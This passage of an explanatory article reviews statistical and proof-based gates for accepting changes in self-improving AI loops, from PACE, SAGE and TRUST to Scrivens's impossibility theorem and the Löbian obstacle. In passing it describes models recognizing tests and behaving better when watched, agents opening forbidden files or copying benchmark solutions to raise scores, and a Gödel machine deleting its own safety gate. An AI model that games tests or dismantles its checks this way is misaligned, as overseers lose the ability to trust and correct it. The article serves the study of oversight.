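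Their model makes the size of the error easy to calculate. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, and *e* the standard deviation of the measurement errors that differ between them. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of σ = √(*s*² + *e*²). On average, the best-scoring of *K* candidates measures κσ above the mean of its group, where κ is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. Only the fraction *s*²/σ² of that lead is real, so luck accounts for

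(1 − *s*²/σ²) × κσ

Suppose the candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 6. The highest-scoring of four candidates will then score, on average, 6.9 points above the group's average, of which about 1.4 points are real and 5.5 are luck. With sixteen candidates, luck contributes 9.5 points, so the winning score becomes less trustworthy as more candidates are tested.

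Hu and Tang tested this on openly available Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions for classification and math tasks. They scored the results on 600 questions that the rewriting loop never used. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current instructions, depending on the setting. In a study with hypotheses fixed in advance, loops that used 16 questions to select rewrites had final selection scores 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on the unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

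The error can be large enough that a loop reports a gain when accuracy has not improved. When a newer Qwen model started from an instruction that was already good, loops with 16 questions reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks. Accuracy on the unused questions fell by 2.2 points on one task and did not change on the other.

A modest remedy is to score the first and latest versions on 64 questions that the loop has never used for selection. In the experiments, this removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is as large as many of the gains, so the check can detect a large exaggeration but can't confirm a small improvement.

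### What PACE and SAGE control

Two gates proposed in 2026 are designed to require stronger evidence, so that fewer candidates pass by luck. Both gates run the current version and the candidate on the same problems and count only the problems where their results differ.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) turns the remaining problems into a series of bets. The gate starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of it that the candidate will win the next problem on which the versions differ. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The gate accepts the candidate when the stake reaches 20, which takes eight straight wins, or ten wins if there is one loss. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the bets are fair at best, so by Ville's inequality the stake has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

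The 5% limit holds no matter when the tester stops, so PACE can stop early and save test runs. An ordinary significance test is no longer valid if the tester keeps checking the result and stops as soon as it looks good.

ZayxShawn tried the gate on small Qwen models while a separate language model proposed edits to their prompts. The gate used 40 problems, and ZayxShawn checked its decisions on 120 others. In runs with one large improvement planted among the proposals, the greedy rule accepted about three changes, and 30 to 42% of them brought no gain on the separate problems. PACE accepted only the planted one. When the proposals included no large improvement and the model's answers varied at random, the greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE accepted fewer than one on average. PACE did worse when the planted gain was smaller, about 18 points, capturing about 14 points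 while the greedy rule captured all of it.

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that an average can hide damage. A candidate that solves 21 new problems and breaks 20 old ones scores higher than its predecessor, but most users would not call it an improvement. SAGE counts wins and losses separately and calculates how likely a record at least that good would be if the candidate were no better. For eight wins and no losses, the probability is about 0.4%, so the candidate passes. For five wins and three losses, it is 36%, so the gate keeps the current version.

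The developer can also make losses count more than wins. If each loss cancels two wins, wins must make up more than two thirds of the problems on which the versions differ. A candidate whose true share of wins was exactly two thirds would still win eight of these problems in a row 3.9% of the time. A separate cap limits the share of already solved problems that a candidate may get wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested SAGE with four models on five benchmarks. In 19 of the 20 combinations, accepted edits broke a smaller share of solved problems under SAGE than under the greedy rule, and in the other the shares were equal. The largest drop was from 45.6% to 0%. Some of this reduction is by design, because the gate caps this kind of loss. The rise in final scores, 8.73 points on average, is better evidence that the gate helped.

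Hu and Tang got a less encouraging result, with none of their stricter rules reliably beating the greedy one over complete runs. On one classification task with two model sizes, using a standard paired test lost 7.4 and 12.3 points of available improvement. SAGE uses the same test when wins and losses count equally. Hu and Tang used only 16 questions for selection in those comparisons, and a small test often can't produce enough wins to prove a real gain. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and ran eight repetitions per setting, so their result is a serious warning against assuming that a stricter gate leads to a better system. It doesn't refute SAGE, which used different tasks and skill documents.

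Each gate's stated error rate holds for one fixed candidate tested on fresh problems. It no longer holds if a loop picks the best of several candidates before the test or reuses the same problems round after round. Both papers describe their guarantees as applying to single comparisons, so neither guarantee limits the errors across a whole run.

### Why a real gain is not evidence of safety

PACE and SAGE guard against mistakenly concluding that a change helps, but a change that does help can still be dangerous. For example, a coding agent might finish more jobs by learning to open files that its instructions forbid, and each extra finished job would count as a win. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the gate can't certify anything the test problems don't cover.

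A developer could apply the same statistics to unsafe acts instead of correct answers, but unsafe acts are usually rare, so the comparison needs many runs. Suppose the old version commits an unsafe act in 1% of runs and the new one in 2%. The two would differ in only about 3 of every 100 paired runs, and in one of those three the new version would look safer by chance. A conventional test at the 5% level needs about 1,800 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting this doubling. A loop that accepts forty edits a night would need about 72,000 runs of new versions to check each edit this way.

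### When the test differs from real use

Some gates test safety directly. In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an improvement loop to make models refuse harmful requests. Each round attacks the current model, trains candidate versions on the attacks that worked, and picks the eligible version with the largest safety gain. To be eligible, a version must still follow instructions and not refuse too many harmless requests. The gate compares each version with the original model on both measures, which prevents small losses from adding up over successive rounds.

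The researchers then tested X-Teaming, a method that spreads an attack over several turns of conversation and that the loop had not used in training. Its average success rate across four models fell from 86.01% to 31.45%, compared with 56.69% against the best of the leading commercial and open models tested. Still, nearly a third of these attacks worked on models that had passed the safety gate.

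The 3/*n* limit has the same weakness, because it covers only the kinds of situation in the test. If 300 clean runs represent 90% of real use and the test left out the other 10%, the harm rate is below about 1% for the jobs the test covered but could be as high as 100% for the rest. The guaranteed limit for all use is then about 11%, and more runs of the same test could never bring it below 10%.

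Lin and colleagues found that results can change sharply with conditions. They froze one agent's skill document and ran the agent 50 times on each of two unseen episodes. In 43 of the runs on the episode that resembled its training, the agent beat a version that had learned nothing. The other episode changed either how the agent saw the market or whom it traded against, and there the agent did worse than that version in 48 runs. Testing only under the familiar conditions would have given good statistical grounds for accepting the document.

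### When the test itself is faulty

The SWE-bench benchmarks measure whether a model can fix problems in real software projects by running tests on its fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported growing contamination in SWE-bench Verified, the most widely used version. Models may have seen its problems or solutions in training. The report recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. By July, OpenAI had audited SWE-bench Pro as well, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

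The benchmark's flaws can raise both the false rejection rate and the false acceptance rate. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some tasks are too strict, vague or misleading, which can make a gate reject correct work. The ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories instead of solving the tasks. Such copying lets a gate accept a candidate that has learned to cheat. If every broken task rejected all correct solutions, an honest agent could score at most about 70%, and a loop that kept selecting for scores above that would be selecting for answers that satisfy faulty tests.

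These tests measure ability, but OpenAI uses such measurements in decisions under its Preparedness Framework and warns that flawed ones can misrepresent safety cases. A developer that underestimates a model's ability could apply weaker safeguards than the model needs. OpenAI recommended the replacement benchmark for only about five months, which suggests that a gate's tests need regular audits.

### When a model recognizes the test

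Even a sound and realistic test can mislead if the model recognizes it as a test and behaves better as a result. Anthropic saw a related habit in February, when Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to a reviewer whom nobody had mentioned. This can happen without any planning by the model, because training rewards whatever the grader scores highly.

If the model recognizes a share *r* of the *n* test runs and behaves safely in all of those, only the other *n*(1 − *r*) runs show how it behaves in real use. The clean-run limit therefore rises from 3/*n* to about 3/[*n*(1 − *r*)]. For example, if the model recognizes 90% of 300 tests, only 30 runs are informative, and a clean record is consistent with a harm rate as high as about 10%, instead of 1%.

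Developers can make tests harder to recognize by building them from records of real work, and they can search the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects it is being tested. That search gives only a minimum for *r*, because a model may recognize a test without writing that it has. If the model recognizes every test, no number of clean runs can establish an upper limit on the harm it does in use.

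## How does the risk add up over many accepted changes?

Suppose a loop puts 1,000 candidate changes through a gate, 10% of them are unsafe, and the gate accepts 1% of the unsafe ones. On average it will accept one of the 100 unsafe candidates, and the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 5,000 candidates, the expected number of unsafe changes accepted is five, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. A loop that tests forty edits a night reaches 1,000 candidates in 25 nights.

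The 63% figure assumes that the gate's errors are independent. If they share a cause, such as a missing test, they tend to cluster. The chance of at least one error is then lower, but the expected number of errors is still one.

The gate's false acceptance rate would have to be about 0.05% to keep the chance of any unsafe acceptance among the first 1,000 candidates below 5%. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a gate meets this rate requires a trial in which it rejects nearly 6,000 different unsafe changes without accepting any.

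### Dividing a risk budget

A developer can also set a risk budget for the whole run and divide it among the tests. The chance of at least one error is never greater than the sum of the chances of each error, even when the errors are related. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use this fact to control the risk of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement. If the total budget is *B*, one of their schedules gives test number *k* an allowance of

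*B* / [*k*(*k* + 1)]

Each allowance equals *B*/*k* − *B*/(*k* + 1), so the middle terms cancel in the sum, which never exceeds *B*, however long the loop runs. With a budget of 5%, the allowed error probability is 2.5% for the first test, 0.045% for the tenth and 0.003% for the fortieth.

The later tests are so strict that they reject most small improvements. Wu and colleagues calculated how often their gate would accept a candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons with the current version, when each test may use at most 512 comparisons. The acceptance rate is 24% in the first test, 4.6% in the tenth and 1% in the fortieth. Even the best possible test would accept the candidate only 4% of the time at that point.

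More evidence can make up for the stricter limits. By a formula that Wu and colleagues give for a simpler test, an 80% chance of accepting the same candidate takes about 2,000 comparisons in the first test and about 5,800 in the thousandth. The number needed per test therefore grows slowly, but a loop with a fixed testing allowance will eventually accept almost nothing.

In one experiment, a loop adjusted the settings of a program for numerical integration over 40 rounds. When a quick screen of eight comparisons decided whether to accept each change, 76.5% of 2,000 runs accepted at least one change that brought no improvement. With the lifetime budget, no run did, but the tests needed about 8.9 times as many comparisons. A thorough test of each change at an ordinary 5% level also accepted no such changes and used fewer comparisons than the budget did, so the budget itself added no benefit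 here.

In simulations with artificial changes, it did cut the share of runs with an error, from 3.35–3.95% to 0.2% or less. But when the available improvements were small, the loop accepted about 0.3 of them per run instead of 1.3. Nearly all the errors it avoided were changes with no effect rather than harmful ones.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same addition to agents that edit their own harness, where each edit influences the next. If the error limits of all the steps add up to 5%, then with 95% probability the total gain is at least the sum of the gains the gate certified. For each limit to be valid, the gate needs suitable new data after every accepted change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) describes a similar limitation of earlier methods for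 controlling errors over a series of tests, which work only if the data come from the same source throughout.

### Limiting the share of bad changes

Under a budget for the whole run, a single error counts as a failure. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, instead limit the expected share of bad changes among the accepted ones. Their gate, TRUST, can relax its next test after each acceptance, because one bad change among 100 is a smaller share than one among ten.

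In tests on question answering and coding with two language models, an average of 45.59% of the changes that a greedy gate accepted either failed to improve the agent or made it worse, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. TRUST also had the highest average final gain of the gates tested, at 24.84 percentage points. Its guarantee depends on an assumption about how much reusing test problems inflates the scores, which a developer would have to justify separately.

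Limiting the share of accepted changes that are bad is a reasonable target for quality, since a later change can repair a small loss, but it is a poor target for severe harm. If a loop accepts 3,600 changes in 90 nights, a 5% limit allows about 180 bad ones.

TRUST can also be set to tolerate small losses. If each change may lower the score by up to half a point, twenty in a row could lower it by nearly ten points without any single change counting as bad. Regulators of medical products call this gradual decline "bio-creep". In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated repeated updates to medical software and found that bio-creep occurred regularly under approval policies without error-rate guarantees. Two policies with such guarantees controlled it and still approved most of the useful updates.

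### Scrivens's impossibility theorem

Budgets and shares both leave open whether a gate can keep its total risk limited while the loop goes on improving forever. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that this is impossible for gates he calls classifiers, which sort changes into safe and unsafe using features that the two kinds partly share. His theorem does not cover verification gates, which require a proof of safety.

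Let δₙ be the gate's false acceptance rate in round *n*, and TPRₙ its true acceptance rate. Scrivens sets two conditions:

- The sum of all δₙ is finite, which limits the total risk.
- The sum of all TPRₙ is infinite, so the loop never stops accepting improvements.

The first condition alone is easy to meet by rejecting everything. The theorem concerns whether a gate can meet both.

The proof starts from the set *A* of feature values that the gate accepts. δₙ is the probability that an unsafe change falls in *A*, and TPRₙ is the probability that a safe one does. At each point, let *L* be the ratio of how often safe changes occur there to how often unsafe ones do. Adding up *L* over the part of the unsafe distribution that lies in *A* gives TPRₙ. Hölder's inequality, a standard limit on the integral of a product, separates the size of *L* from the size of *A*:

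TPRₙ ≤ *C* × δₙ^β

Here β = (α − 1)/α for some α greater than 1, so β is less than 1. *C* depends on α and on how much the safe and unsafe distributions overlap, but not on the gate. Making δₙ small therefore forces TPRₙ to be small.

Suppose, for example, that both kinds of change follow normal distributions whose averages are one standard deviation apart. Taking α = 3 gives β = 2/3 and *C* ≈ 2.72. If the developer sets δₙ = 0.01/*n*², the true acceptance rate in round *n* can be at most about 0.126/*n*^(4/3). These limits add up to about 0.45 over infinitely many rounds, so even if every proposal were safe, the loop would on average accept less than half of one improvement in total.

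The same argument works for any power-law schedule where δₙ falls at least as fast as *c*/*n*^*p*, with *p* greater than 1. As long as *C* stays finite, one can choose α so that *p* × β is also greater than 1, and the true acceptance rates then have a finite sum. Retraining the gate or combining several classifiers does not help if the resulting gate is still applied to the same two distributions.

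### The ceiling over a million rounds

Scrivens also calculates the most that a gate can achieve in a finite run. If *N* is the number of rounds, *B* the sum of the false acceptance rates and Δ the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, the ceiling is

*N* × Φ(Φ⁻¹(*B*/*N*) + Δ)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. For *N* = 1,000,000, *B* = 1 and Δ = 1:

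1. The gate may accept one unsafe change in a million, so *B*/*N* = 0.000001.
2. The corresponding point on the normal curve is Φ⁻¹(0.000001) ≈ −4.75.
3. Adding Δ gives −3.75, and Φ(−3.75) ≈ 0.000087.
4. Multiplying by 1,000,000 gives about 87 accepted improvements per million safe proposals.

A longer run doesn't help much. The ceiling on improvements is 33 for 10,000 rounds, less than three times the ceiling for 100 rounds.

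### What changes when unsafe proposals are rare

Scrivens's δₙ is the probability that the gate accepts a proposal if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ is the probability that it accepts one if it is safe. If the false acceptance rates sum to 1, the expected number of unsafe acceptances is therefore 1 only when every proposal is unsafe, while the 87 improvements require every proposal to be safe. A real loop produces a mix of the two, so both expected counts are lower and depend on the share of proposals that are unsafe.

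If a share *b* of the proposals is unsafe, the expected number of unsafe acceptances is *N* × *b* × δ. A developer who allows one unsafe acceptance in a million rounds can then use a false acceptance rate of 1/(*N* × *b*). With Δ still at 1, the same formula gives:

| Unsafe share of proposals | Allowed false acceptance rate | Safe changes accepted in a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | about 490 |
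| 1% | 0.01% | about 3,200 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | about 18,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 92,000 |

A mediocre gate is therefore far more useful when the proposer rarely suggests anything unsafe. If the unsafe share fell quickly enough, for example as 1/*n*², even a gate with constant error rates could accept improvements forever while keeping the expected number of unsafe acceptances finite. Scrivens's theorem would still hold because the sum of δₙ would be infinite, but that sum would no longer measure the loop's risk.

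The developer would then need evidence that the share of unsafe changes is small and keeps falling. The mathematics does not guarantee this, and a more capable proposer might find more unsafe ways to raise its score.

### Overlap depends on the evidence

The theorem also requires that no set of features occurs only among safe changes. Scrivens argues that this overlap between safe and unsafe changes is unavoidable when a system changes continuous parameters at random and the boundary between safe and unsafe is smooth. He lists exceptions, including discrete changes and loops restricted to changes that someone has already verified. Most harness edits are discrete, but a gate may still be unable to distinguish safe ones from unsafe ones.

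How much the scores of safe and unsafe changes overlap depends on what the gate can measure. In the million-round example, a separation of 4.75 instead of 1 would let the gate accept half of all safe changes at the same false acceptance rate. If the separation comes from averaging independent test runs, it grows with the square root of their number, so raising it from 1 to 4.75 would take about 23 times as many runs per candidate. That is a lot of testing, but it is possible as long as the model does not recognize the tests.

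In a related result, Wu and colleagues prove that the expected number of accepted changes is finite if the total error budget is finite and there is a fixed limit on how strongly any one test can favor a real improvement over a useless change. They warn that this does not mean every safe system must stop improving, because a loop that gathers more evidence as it goes may fall outside the result. Their upper bound on that number is also far too large to predict when a practical loop would stop.

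Scrivens's main theorem also assumes that the two distributions stay the same from round to round. That is a strong assumption for a loop whose accepted changes can alter the proposer. He says the finite ceiling does not need this assumption, but the proof uses the same separation Δ in every round, so the figure of 87 applies only if Δ stays constant.

### An exception for slow schedules

Scrivens acknowledges that the theorem does not cover every schedule with a finite sum. One exception is δₙ = 1/(*n* ln² *n*), starting from the second round. Its total risk is finite, but it falls more slowly than any of the power laws in the theorem.

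A stricter gate accepts fewer safe changes, but the ratio of its true acceptance rate to its false acceptance rate rises. With Δ = 1, the best gate's true acceptance rate is about 9 times its false acceptance rate when the false acceptance rate is 1%, and 87 times when it is one in a million. For normal distributions, this ratio rises fast enough that the true acceptance rates sum to infinity under the slow schedule. A classifier can therefore meet both of Scrivens's conditions under this schedule, and the impossibility result applies only to schedules that tighten faster.

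The exception helps little in practice because the finite ceiling still applies. The loop would keep improving forever, but in a million rounds with a total of *B* = 1, it could accept at most 87 improvements per million safe proposals.

### Does a loop need infinitely many improvements?

Scrivens defends the second condition as the weakest way to say a loop keeps improving, since any finite target would be arbitrary. But developers may want only a fixed number of useful changes, and Scrivens accepts that a classifier may be good enough for a run of 100 rounds or fewer with a generous risk budget. The theorem also counts every improvement equally, so it doesn't show whether 87 accepted changes would transform a system or barely affect it.

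Cai and colleagues show that progress can also stop because their gate has a performance ceiling. The gate must allow for measurement error and for possible losses on tasks that the agent already does well. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. If the gate tolerates an average change of 5 percentage points on tasks that used to succeed, and the combined measurement error is 3 points, it can't confirm any further improvement once the agent succeeds on about 92% of tasks. A second rule, which measures each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the worst, can raise this ceiling.

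### How established the theorem is

Scrivens's two papers on the subject are single-author preprints. He says that the inequality for each round is standard and that the rest of the proof takes only a few lines. The power-law result follows from its assumptions, and the similar theorem by Wu and colleagues gives it some independent support.

Scrivens says that his pair of conditions has no precedent, but this is less clear, because Wu and colleagues credit Feng, Emerson and Simon with describing earlier how the power to approve good updates declines as an error budget runs out. Scrivens also makes a mistake in the appendix, where he extends the theorem to distributions that change over time. He states the conclusion for every schedule with a finite sum, which contradicts his own exception. The proof there supports it only for power laws that fall fast enough.

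### The experiments with classifier gates

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tested such gates on a neural network controller with 240 parameters, which steered a simulated robot around three obstacles. Each round made small random changes to the parameters, and a simulation of the robot's movements determined which changes were actually safe. About 81% of them made a safe controller unsafe.

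Scrivens tested 18 gates, three of which were designed for the task and ran for 500 rounds. The first, a small network trained once in advance, accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones, little better than chance. The second kept retraining and rejected everything after round 42. The third, a hybrid with a rule from control theory, accepted 9% of unsafe changes and 5% of safe ones.

The other 15 combined common types of classifier with different descriptions of the parameters. Two deep networks classified all 1,000 of their training examples correctly, but in the trial their false acceptance rates summed to 52 and 57, while their true acceptance rates summed to 66 and 70. Scrivens also tested five classifiers on each of three other simulated robots. On one, a running robot called HalfCheetah, all five accepted unsafe changes at a higher rate than safe ones.

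Scrivens concludes that all 18 gates failed his two conditions. But the gates ran at their usual thresholds, and any constant false acceptance rate above zero adds up to infinity over an infinite run, so they were bound to fail the first condition. A real test of the theorem would tighten the threshold each round and record how many improvements the gate rejected.

The experiments show that parameters alone may give a gate little information for telling safe changes from unsafe ones. On the three other robots, the measured separation between the two was only 0.059 to 0.091. With a separation of 0.09, the ceiling over a million rounds falls from 87 improvements to fewer than two. In another test, Scrivens created artificial data with a separation of 2. The best classifier accepted 86.4% of safe changes, but also 18.5% of unsafe ones.

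Scrivens compared three methods from safe reinforcement learning, first with short simulations and then with the full simulation that defined safety. The results were much better with the full simulation, where two of the three methods accepted no unsafe changes and still accepted many safe ones. Nobody has a comparable simulation that settles whether a change to a large language model is safe.

### Limiting what the loop can become

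Each new test in a loop is another chance to be fooled, so a lifetime budget gets stricter over time. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) instead limit the whole family of models that the loop can ever reach. They study whether a system can still learn reliably from data after it has changed how it learns.

The limit concerns capacity, which is the size of the largest set of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. For example, consider a system that sorts points on a line according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative. A polynomial of degree *d* can produce any labeling of *d* + 1 points. With 20 data points, a system that has reached degree 19 can fit any labels, including random ones, so a perfect fit gives no evidence of how the system will perform on new data.

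Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that the standard learning guarantee survives self-modification if and only if the capacity of all reachable models, taken together, stays bounded. Under this guarantee, a system with enough data will do almost as well as the best model in the family, whatever the source of the data. Without the bound, no fixed amount of data is enough for every possible source. A loop can lose the bound through a series of reasonable steps, each raising the degree of a polynomial model by one because the fit improves.

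Their two-gate rule enforces the bound by requiring that a change pass both of these checks:

- The new model's error on a separate validation set must be lower than the old model's by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely measurement error and τ is the required real gain.
- The new family of models must lie within a larger family with a fixed capacity limit, which the developer chose before seeing the validation data.

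The first check uses 2ε because the old model's measured error may be too high by ε while the new model's is too low by ε. If ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1 percentage point, the measured error must fall by 5 points to guarantee a real reduction of at least 1 point.

The second check makes ε valid for every model in the permitted family at once, so the chance of an error does not grow with the number of accepted changes, and the loop may reuse the same validation set. This requires a lot of data. Ignoring constants and a smaller term, ε is about √(*K*/*n*) for capacity *K* and *n* validation examples. With a capacity of 100, an ε of 2 points requires 250,000 examples. With a capacity of one million, a million examples give an ε of 100 points, which is useless. The rule is therefore hard to apply to large neural networks without a much tighter measure of capacity.

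The required gain also limits the number of changes. If a system starts with a 30% error rate, the best permitted model has a 5% error rate, and each change must reduce the error rate by at least 1 percentage point, the loop can accept at most 25 changes. Even a gate that never made a mistake would then fail Scrivens's second condition, because no further change could achieve the required gain.

These guarantees concern prediction error, so a model could satisfy them and still act unsafely. They also assume that the data always come from the same source and that the loop cannot weaken the gate. An agent that selects changes for short-term gains may favor a higher capacity limit, because larger models fit the available data better. Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or applying the same capacity limit to every change to the gate, but they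 do not claim to have solved the problem of protecting it.

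## Can proof give a stronger guarantee than testing?

The limit that Scrivens proved for classifiers does not apply to a verification gate, which accepts a change only with a proof that it meets a stated specification. Scrivens calls such a gate sound if every change it accepts is safe, meaning that the change meets the specification. A sound gate's false acceptance rate for the proved property is zero in every round, so the risk of violating that property does not build up, even over 3,600 accepted changes.

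A sound gate can still reject many good changes, since even a gate that rejects everything is sound. Suppose the specification forbids a coding agent's memory code from writing files outside one folder. A checker can find every instruction in the code that writes a file. If each one uses a fixed path inside the folder, the proof succeeds. If one takes its path from the model's output, the checker can't prove that the file will go inside the folder, so the gate rejects the edit even if the model would always have chosen a path inside it. The builder can often solve this by adding a line of code that refuses any path outside the folder.

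### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, took this idea to its limit. His theoretical machine starts with a program in two parts, one that interacts with the outside world and one that searches for proofs. The program also contains axioms, which are statements assumed to be true. They describe the hardware, the program itself, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its lifetime.

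The searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now has higher utility than leaving the program as it is. When it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the searcher. Leaving the program as it is would include the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that waiting is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite is globally optimal in this sense, as long as the axioms are consistent.

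The machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. Even a short proof can take a very long time to find. The initial searcher divides its time among small proof-writing programs. With ten kinds of instruction, a program of 20 instructions gets one part in 10²⁰ of the time, so the search could take about 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber's result that the search has the best possible order of complexity leaves out this factor because it doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem.

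The Gödel machine proves that a rewrite is useful, not that it is safe. It may replace its utility function if the new one is better according to the old one. Given a valid proof, it may also delete its proof searcher, which is its safety gate. Schmidhuber accepts that this could happen in some environments where endlessly repeating one action earns the most reward, because deleting the searcher would save time.

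### The Löbian obstacle

A further problem arises when the rewritten system will go on acting on proofs of its own. LessWrong's *tiling agents* describes trust between such systems as a formal proof that whatever a successor concludes will be true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, and found that the most straightforward way to formalize this runs into what they call the Löbian obstacle. It comes from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, and it arises as follows:

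1. A parent system takes an action only if it can prove from its axioms, *T*, that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor with the same axioms and the same rule.
3. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs a general argument. The successor will act only when *T* proves that the action is safe, and whatever *T* proves is true, so the action will be safe.
4. For this argument, *T* must prove "if *T* proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" for every possible action.
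5. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove that sentence about an action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. If *T* proved the sentence for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including the harmful ones.
6. The parent therefore can't approve the successor by this argument, even though the successor reasons exactly as it does.

The parent can approve a successor with weaker axioms if *T* can prove those axioms reliable. But each generation would then have to reason from weaker axioms than the last, which defeats the purpose of an improvement loop.

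Relaxing the rule too far causes the opposite problem. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes both problems in a model where an agent treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the world. Some simple approaches can't justify even obviously safe rewrites. Others let an agent put off an important task forever, because each day it can reason that a later version will make sure it gets done.

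Schmidhuber says that a proof of a rewrite's usefulness automatically covers all the later rewrites that the rewrite affects. This is true of any such proof the machine finds, but the obstacle may prevent the machine from finding one if the rewrite's value depends on trusting later proofs.

The obstacle applies to agents that require certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would keep their properties over time, but the paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility.

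A practical loop can also avoid the obstacle by keeping one proof checker outside the loop. The checker verifies each change against the specification without relying on the proposer's reasoning. The loop then can't improve its checker, and the problem of trust returns if the developer lets it install a new one.

### A safe distance around a tested controller

Scrivens's own verification gate, the ball verifier, uses simpler mathematics. It starts from a controller that has already steered a simulated robot safely through a fixed set of journeys. Let *m* be the margin, the closest the robot came to any obstacle. Let *L* be a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how far the robot's path can shift per unit of change in the controller's parameters. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the parameters.

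A change of size *s* shifts the path by at most *L* × *s*. If *s* is less than *m*/*L*, the shift is less than *m*, so the robot can't reach an obstacle on any of those journeys. The gate accepts every change inside the radius *m*/*L* and rejects the rest.

In one of Scrivens's experiments, *m* was 0.326 and *L* was 44.57, which gave a radius of 0.0073. Measuring the size of a change took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds to simulate the journeys. The gate accepted all 500 proposed changes, and none was unsafe.

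These changes, however, were about 30 times smaller than the ones he used to test the classifier gates. With changes of the original size, the ball verifier accepted none. He claims that over a million rounds a verifier could accept about 500,000 improvements while a classifier could accept at most 87, but the verifier's figure assumes changes small enough that half of them fall inside the ball.

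The ball verifier, too, sorts changes by a measured feature, their size. The impossibility theorem does not apply to it because the theorem assumes that no set of feature values occurs only among safe changes, and the sizes inside the ball are such a set. The verifier's advantage therefore depends entirely on knowing *m* and *L*.

Scrivens calculated *L* in two ways for controllers of different sizes. One uses a mathematical bound that he calls provable, and the other tries random changes and multiplies the largest effect by 2.5.

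| Parameters | Radius from the mathematical bound | Radius from trials |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 0.0021 | 0.0262 |
| 2,688 | 0.00017 | 0.0346 |
| 17,408 | 0.00003 | 0.0238 |

Scrivens calls the guarantee unconditional for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, the largest size for which he gives a mathematical bound. At that size, the radius from the bound is nearly 800 times smaller than the one from trials. If a change were spread evenly over all the parameters, each could move by only about 0.0000002. The change sizes he lists as practical match the radius from trials, so the unconditional guarantee doesn't cover them. The guarantee also applies only to the 50 journeys in the test set.

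Once a loop has used up one ball, it can go further by fully testing the new controller and drawing another ball around it. On a simulated robot arm with two obstacles, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten balls, and the reward stopped improving. In one of the five repetitions, the gate accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks. A valid *L* would have ruled this out, but the gate was using an *L* estimated from trials.

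### What the language-model results certify

Scrivens also tried the ball verifier on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. He trained 147,456 adapter weights, extra weights that adjust a model while its original weights stay fixed. The gate had a true acceptance rate of 35.2%. All 50 random changes he tested inside the ball were safe.

A changed model counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6 on unseen Wikipedia text. That limit was twice GPT-2's perplexity after training, which was 16.3. The gate therefore certified only that the model hadn't become much worse at predicting such text. It did not cover whether the model would help an attacker, deceive a user or disobey an instruction.

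Even this guarantee depends on the estimate of *L*. Scrivens estimated *L* from 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five, which gave 0.168. Dividing the margin of 16.31 by 0.168 gives a radius of about 97, but he capped the radius at 2.53, half the size of the adapter's own weights, so the experiment tested a much smaller ball than the formula allowed. Outside the ball, 8 of 100 changes were unsafe, all of them more than 1.5 times the capped radius away. If any of those was closer than 97, the estimate of *L* was wrong.

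By the 3/*n* rule, 50 checks with no failures show only that fewer than about 6% of such random changes are unsafe. Training doesn't move weights at random, and Scrivens acknowledges that he did not study changes chosen to defeat the gate.

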